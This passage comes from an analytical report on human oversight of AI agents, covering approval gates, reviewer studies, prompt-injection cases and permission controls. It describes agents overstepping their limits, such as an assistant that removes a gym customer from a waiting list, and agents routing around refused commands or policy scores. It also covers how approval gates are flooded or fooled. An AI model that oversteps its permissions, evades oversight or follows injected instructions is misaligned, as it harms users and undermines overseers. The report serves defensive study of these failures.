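
The team treats the first three conditions as the requirements for moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is someone who is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. A company therefore cannot make a reviewer morally responsible for an agent's actions just by putting her name on the approval form. If she could not have understood or refused the request, she was not responsible for letting it through. The team warns against treating this as a legal definition.

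The account is more useful for finding faults in oversight than for certifying that it works. The definitions require "sufficient" knowledge and power, but how much is sufficient is deliberately left open because it depends on the system. A company can use the four conditions to discover that its reviewers know too little, but not to work out how much a reviewer of payment software needs to know.

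### Four hard cases

A user who clicks "allow" without reading the request is in the loop by definition, since the agent waits for him and he can refuse. But his oversight is ineffective because he doesn't know what he is allowing. The remedy depends on why he didn't read the request. If the harness showed him a 400-line script, he needs a clearer display or more time. If it showed him one plain line, the problem is his attention or willingness. Sterz and colleagues describe how a long period without bad consequences can lead to "learned carelessness", and frequent requests add fatigue.

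**An incoming email starts an agent at 3am.** The sender triggered the run, but she is a customer or possibly an attacker, not an overseer. The company's staff could stop the agent but do not know it is running. Alerting an engineer at home would put a human on the loop only if the action took longer than he needed to wake up, log in and understand the problem, and a refund takes seconds. It is simpler to let the agent read the complaint and draft a reply, but have the harness hold the refund until someone arrives at nine to review it. A human is then in the loop for the refund, even if they were asleep when the agent requested it. This would not suit an agent that blocks cyberattacks, because a six-hour delay could do more harm than a mistaken block.

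**A person approves a sub-agent only through its parent agent.** Some agents can start other agents, called sub-agents, and give them part of the work. Suppose a manager approves an agent's plan to tidy the supplier database. The agent gives a sub-agent the job of removing duplicates, and the sub-agent decides that two firms with similar names are the same and deletes one record. The manager didn't know about this deletion when approving the plan.

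The manager's approval covers the sub-agent's action only if what she approved specifically included that action. Otherwise, the harness has to apply the same approval gate to the sub-agent's own tool calls. If the sub-agent's approval requests go to the parent agent instead, the approver is an AI system. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when human approval is necessary. A parent agent that chose which requests to pass on to the manager would be making that decision. The manager may also lack causal power, since stopping the parent does not necessarily stop a sub-agent that is already running.

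If one supervisor oversees fifty agents and each requests approval every ten minutes, she receives 300 requests an hour and has 12 seconds for each. If she watches the agents instead, she can give each one 72 seconds of attention an hour. She would do better if the agents called her only when they were stuck. If each agent called once every five hours and each call took three minutes, she would be busy half the time. But if a database failed and all fifty called at once, the last would wait almost two and a half hours. This arrangement also relies on agents recognising when they are stuck.

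Sterz and colleagues suggest selecting in advance which outputs a person should review. That would reduce the reviewer's workload, but her oversight would then be limited by how well the outputs were selected.

Fifty is high by present standards. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. A growing number of researchers were running four or more agents at once, although the agent count includes sub-agents.

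### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records from late 2025 and early 2026 to examine how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in ordinary use. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, which removes these requests, in about 20 percent of sessions. By the time users had reached 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent.

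Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users about 9 percent. In the study, a turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

The 99.9th percentile of turn length also rose, from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January, before declining somewhat from mid-January. The median turn remained short, at about 45 seconds.

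These figures could mean that people oversee an agent less as they get used to it, giving up the chance to refuse its actions in advance and then letting about nine turns in ten run without interruption. Anthropic favours the view that experienced users move from approving actions to watching them. Users who approve each step can object before it runs, so they rarely need to interrupt. Once they let the agent run, they have to interrupt to object, so interruptions would be expected to rise if they were still paying attention.

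The figures fit both readings. They are averages, so the extra interruptions could have come from sessions in which users still approved actions, while the sessions on auto-approval went unwatched. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more human input. A 45-minute turn without interruption looks the same in the data whether the user followed every step or left the room.

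Many interruptions had little to do with preventing harm. The study used Claude to classify users' reasons for interrupting. The two most common were that the agent lacked technical context or needed correcting (32 percent) and that it was slow, hanging or excessive (17 percent). To choose between the interpretations, researchers would need to know how many harmful actions each group of users stopped and how many it missed.

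The agent also stopped on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. About 11 percent of its stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. This brings a person into the loop, but only when the agent chooses to ask, and an agent that mistakes the live database for a test copy has no reason to ask before wiping it.

The study also examined nearly a million tool calls made through Anthropic's public interface, which other companies use to build their own agents. About 73 percent appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, which is a much looser standard than human approval. People were involved in 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on highly complex ones. Claude made these classifications too, and it sometimes reported a human where there was none, partly because a transcript can contain a person's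 words when nobody is steering the agent. For example, the customer who sent the 3am email could easily count as a human in the loop. Anthropic therefore treats the figures as upper limits. Only 0.8 percent of the calls appeared to be irreversible, but that is about 8,000 calls.

Anthropic argues that regulators should not require humans to approve every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company sells the agent, so it benefits from lighter rules, but its objection is reasonable when most actions are trivial. The objection is much weaker against a rule that covers only dangerous actions, such as deleting customer records, and the study did not test such a rule.

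Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) announced that an automated check would replace manual approval by default on several subscription plans. Many users will therefore have no human in the loop unless they change the settings, so later figures on auto-approval will be a weaker measure of how much people trust the agent.

OpenAI looked at tasks its researchers had given to coding agents over six months and estimated how long each would have taken a person. Among successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range, over half involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI concludes that agents still require significant human steering to succeed. But steering an agent towards a good result is different from checking it for harm. A researcher who supplies a missing file name may never look at what else the agent has changed. The figure also leaves out failed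 tasks, which could include those that a person stopped because the agent was doing something dangerous.

### What official texts require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that a system can qualify if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that falls under certain EU product laws. It can also qualify if its intended use falls in one of eight listed areas, such as the administration of justice or access to education. An agent that fixes billing software or orders spare parts would usually meet neither condition.

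General-purpose agents are harder to classify. The European Commission's draft guidelines, published in May 2026, would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all relevant material, including instructions and contracts. A disclaimer would not be enough if the same material showed that such uses were feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

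The requirement does not apply yet. In June 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

Even then, Article 14 will not require a person to approve each action. The text that the European Parliament approved in 2024, which Sterz and colleagues analysed, requires overseers to be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. They must also remain aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it. These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", and a company could meet much of them with a human on the loop.

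Most of the list corresponds to the team's conditions of power, knowledge and self-control, but it barely covers the overseer's intentions. The team also points out that the list doesn't require the overseer to understand the system's input. This is a serious omission for agents, because an overseer who sees a well-formed payment request, but not the malicious email that prompted it, may have no way to tell that the payment is fraudulent. Gardhouse and colleagues judge the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people.

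The May 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners goes further, but it is general advice with no legal force. It recommends human approval for high-impact actions, including system resets, the deletion of critical records and network egress (sending data out of the organisation's network). A coding agent sends data out even when it looks something up on the web, so a company that followed the advice literally could have a great many requests to approve. The guidance also recommends live monitoring and the ability to reverse actions afterwards.

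Singapore's government also asks organisations to decide when a person must give approval, including for irreversible actions and unusual behaviour. None of these texts calls for a person to approve every tool call, which would be impossible for an agent that makes thousands.

Some binding law already applies in Europe. For example, the General Data Protection Regulation limits solely automated decisions about people. But neither that rule nor Article 14 of the EU AI Act would normally cover an agent that orders spare parts, so the firm decides whether anybody approves the orders.

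## Human approval of agents' actions

A firm that wants somebody to approve its agent's orders needs an approval gate, a point where the harness stops and waits for a person to allow or refuse a tool call. The practitioners' second premise is that people cannot review tool calls well at the speed and volume at which agents make them. Experiments mostly support this premise, although what people see at the gate seems to greatly affect how well they do.

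### What happens at the gate

The type of tool call usually determines whether the harness pauses for human approval. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the company's coding agent by default required approval for every file write and every shell command (an instruction to the computer's operating system). Such a rule is easy to enforce, but it treats a command that lists a folder's contents the same as one that deletes the folder.

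Suppose the agent fixing the sales tax bug asks to run "python3 setup.py". The developer will probably see that command and little else. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in commercial products show the raw command on a single line, and that a few ask only whether to allow "this action". *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that the command looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. Prompts also tend to leave out what the agent read before asking, what the user told it not to do, and whether anyone could reverse the result.

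If the developer clicks "allow", the harness runs the command and the agent continues. If she refuses, the agent looks for another way to reach its goal. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle approval prompts, notes that agents do this by design. Refusing a command therefore doesn't prevent the agent from achieving the same effect another way, and its next request may be harder to recognise as an attempt to do so.

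Clicking "Always allow" stops the harness from asking about a whole class of actions, which can be much wider than the user realises. In the conventional system that *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) used for comparison, one click gave the agent unrestricted use of the entire tool. Of the study's 16 participants, 13 said they used the button just to stop the prompts.

Anthropic reported that by June 2026 almost half of Claude Code's active command-line users had created a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Most of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python to run, which in practice permits nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off altogether.

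### Before the act, after it, or only on a warning

Having a person approve an agent's actions before it takes them can prevent any kind of harm, including irreparable harm. But the agent has to wait for approval, and the person has to judge each step without knowing what it will lead to.

In after-the-fact review, a person examines all of an agent's work once a task is finished. This is easier to fit into a day, and the reviewer can see how the steps fit together. But *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a person who reviews a consequential change after it has happened is not a meaningful control. That is right for a payment that has left the bank, but a reviewer can still stop a batch of invoices that the bank won't pay until Friday.

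Under the third pattern, escalation, the harness allows most actions and asks a person only when a rule or an automated checker detects a risk. Anthropic's auto mode now works roughly this way, although *Reframing LLM Agent Security* had described escalation as an academic idea with no commercial use. When auto mode's checker blocks an action, the agent tries a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness goes back to manual approval.

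Developers mix these patterns. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers set limits before starting an agent, agreed a plan with it, watched it work and reviewed the results. Agreeing a plan seems to engage people more than approving single steps. Anthropic says Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of permission requests. But some of those rejections must be about taste or design, and approving a plan does not guarantee that the agent will follow it.

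### Five ways approval fails

If a developer gets 200 approval requests a day and spends one minute on each, they take 3 hours 20 minutes, or nearly half her working day. At five seconds each, they take under 17 minutes, but that gives her only enough time to recognise a familiar command, not to open the script that it runs. People in this position develop approval fatigue, in which they keep clicking but stop looking carefully at the requests.

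An attacker can deliberately overload an approver by flooding them with requests. In simulations for *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), this attack always worked when the number of requests was unlimited, and worked 45 to 60 percent of the time under most designs that limited the number. The approvers were simulated, so the percentages may not hold for people.

Time pressure can undermine even a single approval decision. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described skipping reviews when they faced a deadline. The study warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of growing trust, since it may come from habit, tiredness or a need to keep moving. A harness that widened an agent's permissions because its user kept clicking "allow" could be giving the agent more freedom just when the user is too tired to review its actions.

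More time would not help a reviewer if the approval prompt lacks the necessary facts. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the totals to an outside auditor. A malicious note from a vendor leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable, so even a careful person who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it.

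Even people with enough time and information may defer to an agent out of automation bias. Unlike fatigue, this bias can affect the first request of the day as much as the last. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers treated passing tests as a guarantee that an agent's code was correct.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers a coding agent and a series of small Python tasks. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not catch. The instructions warned that passing the checks proved only basic functionality. The programmers fixed 28 of the 71 defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five.

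Finally, a reviewer may lack the skill to judge the request. In the same experiment, beginners resolved 17 percent of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. These figures are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the direction is unsurprising. Human approval becomes a less reliable check if working with agents weakens reviewers' skills. One interviewee said her coding was getting rusty because she generated everything with AI.

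### The 93 percent approval rate

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93 percent of the agent's permission prompts. By August 2026, the company put the figure at 97 percent. Anthropic suggests that many users click by reflex, but acknowledges that most of the prompts are probably for safe commands.

A perfect reviewer would approve every harmless request and refuse every dangerous one, so her approval rate would equal the share of requests that were harmless. Suppose 4 of the 200 requests the developer reviews each day are dangerous. If she refuses exactly those 4, she approves 98 percent. If she refuses 4 at random, she also approves 98 percent, but on most days she will catch none of the dangerous ones. At a 93 percent approval rate, she refuses 14 requests, which could include all 4 dangerous ones or none.

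The rise from 93 to 97 percent is ambiguous for the same reason. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have made fewer requests that deserved refusal. To tell which happened, researchers need to know which requests were dangerous, and they can do this by planting dangerous requests themselves.

### How often people catch a harmful action

Anthropic ran the largest such test, with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

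The testers were not risking their own code, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval with its own automated check. Anthropic does not say how it chose when to show the dangerous prompt, so the testers who had already seen 50 prompts may have been clicking through quickly from the start. But even if real stakes had tripled the refusal rate, testers would still have approved most of the commands.

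Hossain and colleagues got better results. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each of them 12 requests to judge, half of them malicious. The volunteers were divided equally among four screens:

- With a short description of the action, they approved 55 percent of the harmful requests.
- With the exact details of the action added, they approved 43 percent.
- With the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps as well, they approved 32.5 percent.
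- With the same facts arranged to show the combined consequence of those steps, they approved 24 percent.

The gain from rearranging the facts is uncertain, since the 95 percent interval runs from 20 points better than the log to 4 points worse. Volunteers who saw the consequence view also approved slightly fewer harmless requests than those who saw the short description (86 percent against 92 percent), and their typical decision took 33 seconds rather than 16. At 33 seconds each, the developer's 200 requests would take an hour and 50 minutes.

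In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) found no sign that people review actions more carefully when the harness asks for approval less often. Her study had 113 participants without software backgrounds supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The harness asked some participants to approve every action. Others first wrote standing rules for categories such as spending and deleting, and the harness asked them only when their rules required it.

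The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but they blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach. Yan's counts imply that people who approved each action stopped about 60 percent of it, while people with rules stopped about 40 percent. People had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead under the rules. The two conditions differed in ways other than the number of prompts, so the study does not isolate the effect of asking less often.

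People who are not asked to approve an agent's actions rarely notice when something is wrong. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 participants do realistic jobs, such as choosing between job candidates, with agents that an attack had already corrupted. When the only warning was a disclaimer at the start, 8.6 percent of participants noticed anything odd. The share rose to 25 percent when an alert interrupted them and required a response. The paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes, so the comparison between warnings is less reliable than the overall result.

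| Study | Participants | What they supervised | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One dangerous command in a coding session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 80 volunteers | 12 requests each, half malicious | 45% with a short description, 76% with the consequence view |
| Yan | 113 people without software backgrounds | 18 actions, 7 beyond the user's request | About 60% when approving each action |
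| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers | Finished code with hidden defects | 39% |
| Li and colleagues | 303 users | Corrupted agents in everyday and professional tasks | 9% with a disclaimer, 25% with an interrupting alert |

In the three tests of approval gates, people were best at catching harmful requests where these were common. This would make sense if people adjust their suspicion to how often they find something wrong, although the tests also differed in their participants and tasks. A developer whose agent usually behaves well is in a situation closer to that of Anthropic's testers, who saw one dangerous command in a long series of ordinary ones.

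Supervision can still help. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people did tasks on manipulative websites, both alone and while overseeing an agent that operated the screen. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary, overseeing such agents helped people avoid manipulation but narrowed their attention and added to their mental load.

### Whether overseeing agents degrades the overseer

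The August position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that these failures get worse with time: "oversight degrades the overseer". The idea comes from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on the "ironies of automation". As the paper explains it, the more an automated system does, the more its operator's skills and grasp of the situation decay, which leaves the operator least able to step in when it matters most.

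Suppose a coding agent takes over a developer's routine programming. She gets less practice and knows less about how the code works, so she finds it harder to judge the agent's requests and begins to approve them out of habit. If the agent's maker then treats her approvals as a sign of good work and trains the next version on them, that version may become better at winning approval, for instance by writing confident summaries that are easy to skim. Mitchell and colleagues present this last step as a risk that could arise without anyone intending it.

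Their direct evidence about agents is thin. It consists mainly of an interview study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, including Passi, and published complaints from developers who find supervising agents dull. These sources show that oversight is difficult and that people take shortcuts, but neither measures anyone's ability before and after months of supervising an agent.

For evidence of actual decline, Mitchell and colleagues draw on research into earlier kinds of automation, studies of people who accept wrong advice from AI systems, and an experiment that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. This evidence makes the thesis plausible for agents, but writing an essay with a chatbot is not much like approving a database change, and brain connectivity is at best an indirect measure of the ability to spot a bad command.

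Dissanayake and colleagues offer some contrary evidence. Participants who had used agents more were no better or worse at resolving hidden defects. After the researchers showed everyone how their first three solutions had actually performed, the success rate on hidden defects rose from 28 to 51 percent in the second round. A single-session experiment with 36 people cannot rule out a slow loss of skill, but it suggests that overseers can improve when they find out what they missed.

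The slogan also covers two different problems. Anthropic's testers got worse within a session, which looks like fatigue, and rest might cure it. Loss of skill would take longer, and its remedy would be practice. It would also come more from giving up the underlying work than from overseeing, so a developer who still wrote her own code two days a week might keep her judgement. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI, along with breaks, rotation between tasks and planted errors to test whether a reviewer is still paying attention.

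They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a long plan is unfolding. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but only studies that follow overseers for months could settle whether people will adapt.

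### Approval at its best

Most of these failures come from asking people to approve too much while telling them too little. In a better arrangement, a buyer's purchasing agent needs her approval for a £40,000 machine. She gets four such requests a week and can spend ten minutes on each. She has bought machines for years, and the requests reach her in the morning, before she is tired. Her screen shows the instruction she gave, the exact order, and where the agent found the supplier's bank details.

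If she caught 60 percent of the wrong orders, about the rate in Yan's study, the firm would avoid those mistakes with 40 minutes of her time a week. Recovering the money after paying the supplier would cost more. In the post announcing that manual approval would no longer be the default, Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

None of the experiments above tested this arrangement, in which an experienced person makes a few decisions that affect her own firm. She might do much better than the volunteers. But bad requests can still be rare even when she receives few requests. If every order is correct for a year, she will have approved about 200 good ones in a row and may expect the next to be good too.

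Planted errors might help reviewers catch real ones. Dissanayake's programmers resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, but if the effect is real, the benefit of an occasional planted error would fade quickly.

### Deciding which actions need approval

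The buyer sees only four requests a week because the system exempts the rest from her approval. A spending limit is the simplest way to do this, but an agent could stay under a £40,000 limit by splitting a purchase into five orders of £8,000. Users can write their own rules, but Yan's participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left those decisions to be made case by case. *Approve What, Exactly?* concludes that an agent's claim about where a call came from is not a reliable reason to skip approval.

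Steps that all look harmless can also produce a harmful result, as with the auditor and the invoices. Hossain and colleagues built their consequence view to address this problem, using software that tracks which files an agent made from which data. Their volunteers approved 22 of 80 such requests with the consequence view and 29 of 80 with the chronological log. But where the violation depended on a chain of several steps, they approved 7 of 30 with each display.

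The tracking software had the same difficulty without its record of earlier events. It caught 69 of 80 violations of this kind with the record, and only 16 after the researchers removed it. Checking one action at a time is therefore a poor way for either people or software to find these violations.

When software decides whether to consult a person, a harmful action can get through because the software misses it or because the person approves it. Across all kinds of violation, the software detected 89 percent, and volunteers with the consequence view refused 76 percent of the harmful requests they saw. If both rates held in a live system and the harness asked a person about each alert, it would stop about 0.89 × 0.76 = 68 percent of harmful actions. Automatically blocking every flagged action would stop 89 percent, but it would also block some legitimate work.

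Hossain and colleagues suggest having software block clear violations automatically and send a person only the cases it lacks the evidence to decide. The person would then mostly approve legitimate work that the software would otherwise have blocked, and the firm would depend on the software to recognise harm in all the other cases.

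## Permissions, isolation and fixed rules

Software can stop some harmful actions without having to classify them as harmful. If a purchasing agent's account has a limit of £500 per order, an order for £40,000 will fail whether it is a mistake, a fraud or a good deal. The limit works even if no test predicted the agent's behaviour and nobody notices anything odd. Such controls still miss some harmful actions, as the practitioners' third premise states, because an agent can do a lot of damage with actions that its owner meant to allow.

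### Where the limits take effect

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires, and only for as long as the task requires it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe two assistants that have more access than they need. One manages a person's calendar but can read everyone's meetings, and the other helps with email but can write to any inbox.

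The harness can enforce least privilege by offering the model only the tools it needs and rejecting requests for any others. This is less effective for a coding agent, which usually has a tool for running shell commands. Without an email tool, the agent could still send email through a shell command. To prevent that, the operating system has to block the connection, or the mail server has to reject the agent's login. Limits are generally hardest to get around when the system that holds the data or the money enforces them. For example, a database server that gives an agent a read-only login will reject a deletion no matter which tool or script sent it.

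Short-lived credentials limit how long an agent has access. A credential is the key or token an agent presents to a service, which rejects it once it has expired. If an agent needs the payroll system for one hour a week, a permanent credential also leaves payroll exposed for the other 167 hours. But the service has to check the credential at every request. In one of the agencies' hypothetical scenarios, a customer support agent relies on permission decisions saved when it started, so an attacker who later takes over its scheduling component can use account functions that should have required a fresh check.

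Isolation means running an agent where it cannot reach systems or data outside a set boundary. The usual methods are a container, which walls off a program's files and network connections, and a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Vakulov treats isolation as the last layer, which contains the damage after other controls fail. The agencies also advise running agents where they cannot write to logs. That would have stopped their hypothetical patching agent from deleting the firewall logs at an insider's request.

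An agent can split a purchase to stay under a per-order limit, so it also needs a limit on total spending, such as £2,000 a day. But if each harness keeps its own total, ten agents could spend £20,000 a day between them, so it is safer to put the limit on the account they share.

| Control | What enforces it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Short list of tools | The harness | A general tool, such as a shell, can do the work of the missing ones |
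| Restricted login | The database, mail server or other service | The agent misuses the access it has |
| Short-lived credential | The service that accepts it | Misuse before it expires |
| Isolation | The operating system, virtual machine and network firewall | Damage inside the boundary, or through an opening nobody noticed |
| Spending limit | The payment service or shared account | Bad purchases below the limit |

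### Separating the reader from the actor

A confused deputy is a trusted program induced to use its access on behalf of someone who lacks it. The patching agent is an example, since the insider could not have deleted the firewall logs himself. One remedy is to check the requester's permissions as well as the agent's, so that the agent would refuse to do anything for the insider that he could not do directly.

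This remedy does not help much against prompt injection. Suppose a finance manager's agent reads a stranger's email containing a hidden instruction to pay the sender. The payment service receives a request made on behalf of the manager, who is allowed to make payments. Nothing in the request shows that the instruction came from the stranger.

A firm can deal with this by dividing the work between two agents. The agencies recommend separate roles with clear boundaries, including a "Reader" and an "Actuator". The reader might open a supplier's invoice and fill in a form with the supplier's number, the amount and the due date. The harness checks that the supplier exists and that the amount is a number, then passes the form to the actuator, which pays the bank account already on file. If the invoice contains an instruction to pay somebody else, the reader can't pass it on because the form has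 no field for it.

The attacker could still get the reader to report the wrong amount, so the firm would also need a spending limit. The form also has to stay rigid, because if somebody adds a notes box that the paying agent reads, an attacker can write instructions there.

### Ransomware and a gym class

When they work as intended, these controls limit what an agent can do, but they do not guarantee that a permitted action is the right one. Leigh McMullen, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, gave an example at a conference in Sydney, reported in Computer Weekly's *Why AI agents are one prompt away from ransomware*. He imagined telling an agent to find files that nobody had touched in six months, upload them to the cloud and encrypt the local copies.

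Reading, uploading and encrypting files is an ordinary way to free up disk space, and it is also what many ransomware gangs do before demanding money for the key. McMullen said that the two are the same use case and that "you're not going to be able to tell them apart behaviourally". An agent allowed to take these steps has all the permissions it needs for either.

A firm can restrict where an agent can send files and who holds the encryption keys. If the network allows uploads only to the firm's own storage, and the encryption service uses only keys that the firm controls, a hijacked agent could encrypt the wrong files, but nobody could demand a ransom to unlock them. Staff might lose a morning's work while somebody decrypts the files.

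McMullen also worried about an agent keeping such permissions indefinitely. If the archiving job takes two hours and runs twice a year, temporary access would expose the files for four hours a year instead of 8,760, though an attack during those hours could still succeed.

An agent can also do harm in a system that its owner does not control. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not put them back. The user had asked for a booking but had not approved either action. The user could not set permissions on the gym's waiting list, so only the gym's software could have blocked the change.

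### Rules about sequences

Ordinary permissions judge each action separately, although some actions are harmful only because of what came before them. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose rules that take an agent's earlier steps into account. They call the sequence of steps a path and define a policy j as a function:

πⱼ(A, Pᵢ, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

- A is the agent's identity, with registered details such as its purpose and owner.
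- Pᵢ is the path so far, meaning every step the agent has completed, with its inputs and outputs.
- s* is the action that the agent proposes to take next.
- Σ is a record shared across all the organisation's agents, such as which of them have handled which kinds of data.

Before action s* takes effect, a program called a policy engine calculates the probability that the action would violate the policy. This calculation must be deterministic, so that the same action in the same circumstances always gets the same score and an auditor can reproduce the decision.

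Conventional access control is a special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. It returns 0 if the action is on the agent's list and 1 if it is not. An instruction in the prompt, such as "never email customer data", is not a policy in this sense, because it may make a violation less likely but does not block one.

An agent that investigates late deliveries might have permission to read customer records and email courier companies. On Monday, it emails a courier to ask for a delivery log, then reads the customer records and writes a report for its manager. On Tuesday, it reads the records before emailing the courier. Access control gives every one of these actions a score of 0 because each is on the list of permitted actions.

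Kaptein and colleagues suggest a rule that would distinguish Monday's email from Tuesday's. Each source of data has a sensitivity label, and the engine records the highest label the agent has encountered during the task. When the agent tries to send anything outside the organisation, the score is that label divided by the maximum. Suppose customer records have a label of 8 out of 10. Monday's email scores 0 because the agent had not read anything sensitive, and Tuesday's scores 8/10 = 0.8 because it had read customer records. If the firm has set the engine to pause for human approval at 0.5 and to refuse at 0.9, the engine lets Monday's email through and holds Tuesday's for the manager's approval.

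This rule is crude because it depends on what the agent has read and not on what it is sending. Tuesday's email would score 0.8 even if it said only "thank you". The rule could also miss a leak if an agent saved customer details in its notes on Tuesday and emailed them in a new task on Wednesday, because the new task would start with a clean record. To prevent this, the engine would have to label the notes as sensitive too.

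The shared record is for cases in which agents' combined actions break a rule although no single agent does anything wrong. A bank might have one agent that advises on confidential deals and another that trades shares. If the first reads about a pending takeover and then delegates work to the second, together they breach the bank's rules, although each stayed within its permissions. An engine that had access to only one agent's path could not detect this.

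When several policies apply to an action, the engine combines their scores as v = 1 − Π(1 − πⱼ), the probability that at least one policy is violated if the policies are independent. Scores of 0.8 and 0.3 combine to 1 − 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.86. According to the paper, a large set of policies can block an action that none of them would block alone. For example, 20 scores of 0.05 combine to 0.64, which would be enough to pause the delivery agent.

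The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. Two of its three authors are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company developing a policy engine. Kyvvu's scores indicate how serious a concern is, but they are not yet measured probabilities. The basic idea does have some independent support, because Hossain and colleagues' tracking software missed most multi-step violations when it ran without its record of earlier events.

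These rules are hard to apply to agents that write code. If an agent writes a script that reads the customer records and emails them, the engine may detect only one step, "run a script". Kaptein and colleagues suggest running such code in an isolated environment that exposes each of its actions to the engine, but they acknowledge that the engineering is unsolved. They also assume that agents do not plan ways around the rules, an assumption they call fragile. An agent that had access to its own scores might learn to reach a forbidden result through steps that each score low.

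### Duties and exceptions

Firms also need rules about what an agent must do after a permitted action, and about who can make exceptions. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, June 2026) proposes rules that draw on deontic logic, the formal study of permission and duty. Besides permissions and prohibitions, these rules include obligations, and dispensations that release an agent from an obligation in particular circumstances.

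In one example, an agent may install software on a company machine but must notify the head of security. The engine permits the installation, tells the agent about the duty, and records a deadline. If the agent misses the deadline, the engine alerts someone. By then the software is already on the machine, so the obligation helps people find out about a bad installation but does not prevent it. To prevent one, the firm could use one of Kaptein and colleagues' path policies, which can require a human approval in the path before an action goes ahead.

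In a second example of conflicting rules, a company forbids agents to export regulated data but lets them do so with a waiver from its compliance office. The policy states that the waiver overrides the ban and names the office whose waivers count. Many existing systems instead settle such conflicts by the order in which the rules happen to be listed. The engine refuses any action that no rule permits. It also refuses when it breaks down or takes too long.

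The deontic rules can also cover whole categories. If a hospital's policy forbids agents to read protected health information, and its data catalogue classes a child's cancer record as protected health information, the ban applies to that record without anyone having to list it. But if somebody files the record in the wrong category, the agent may be able to read it.

The two proposals address different weaknesses of ordinary permissions. Kaptein and colleagues' policies depend on what the agent has already done, as the delivery example requires. Joshi and colleagues' prototype reduces each request to an actor, an action and a target, then returns a decision with any duties attached. It is better suited to a company whose rules have many exceptions and several authorities. The prototype responds in under 10 milliseconds, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle, but it only simulates credential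 checks. Both proposals keep the decision outside the model, but neither can assess whether a permitted payment is sensible.

### Tests with an open door

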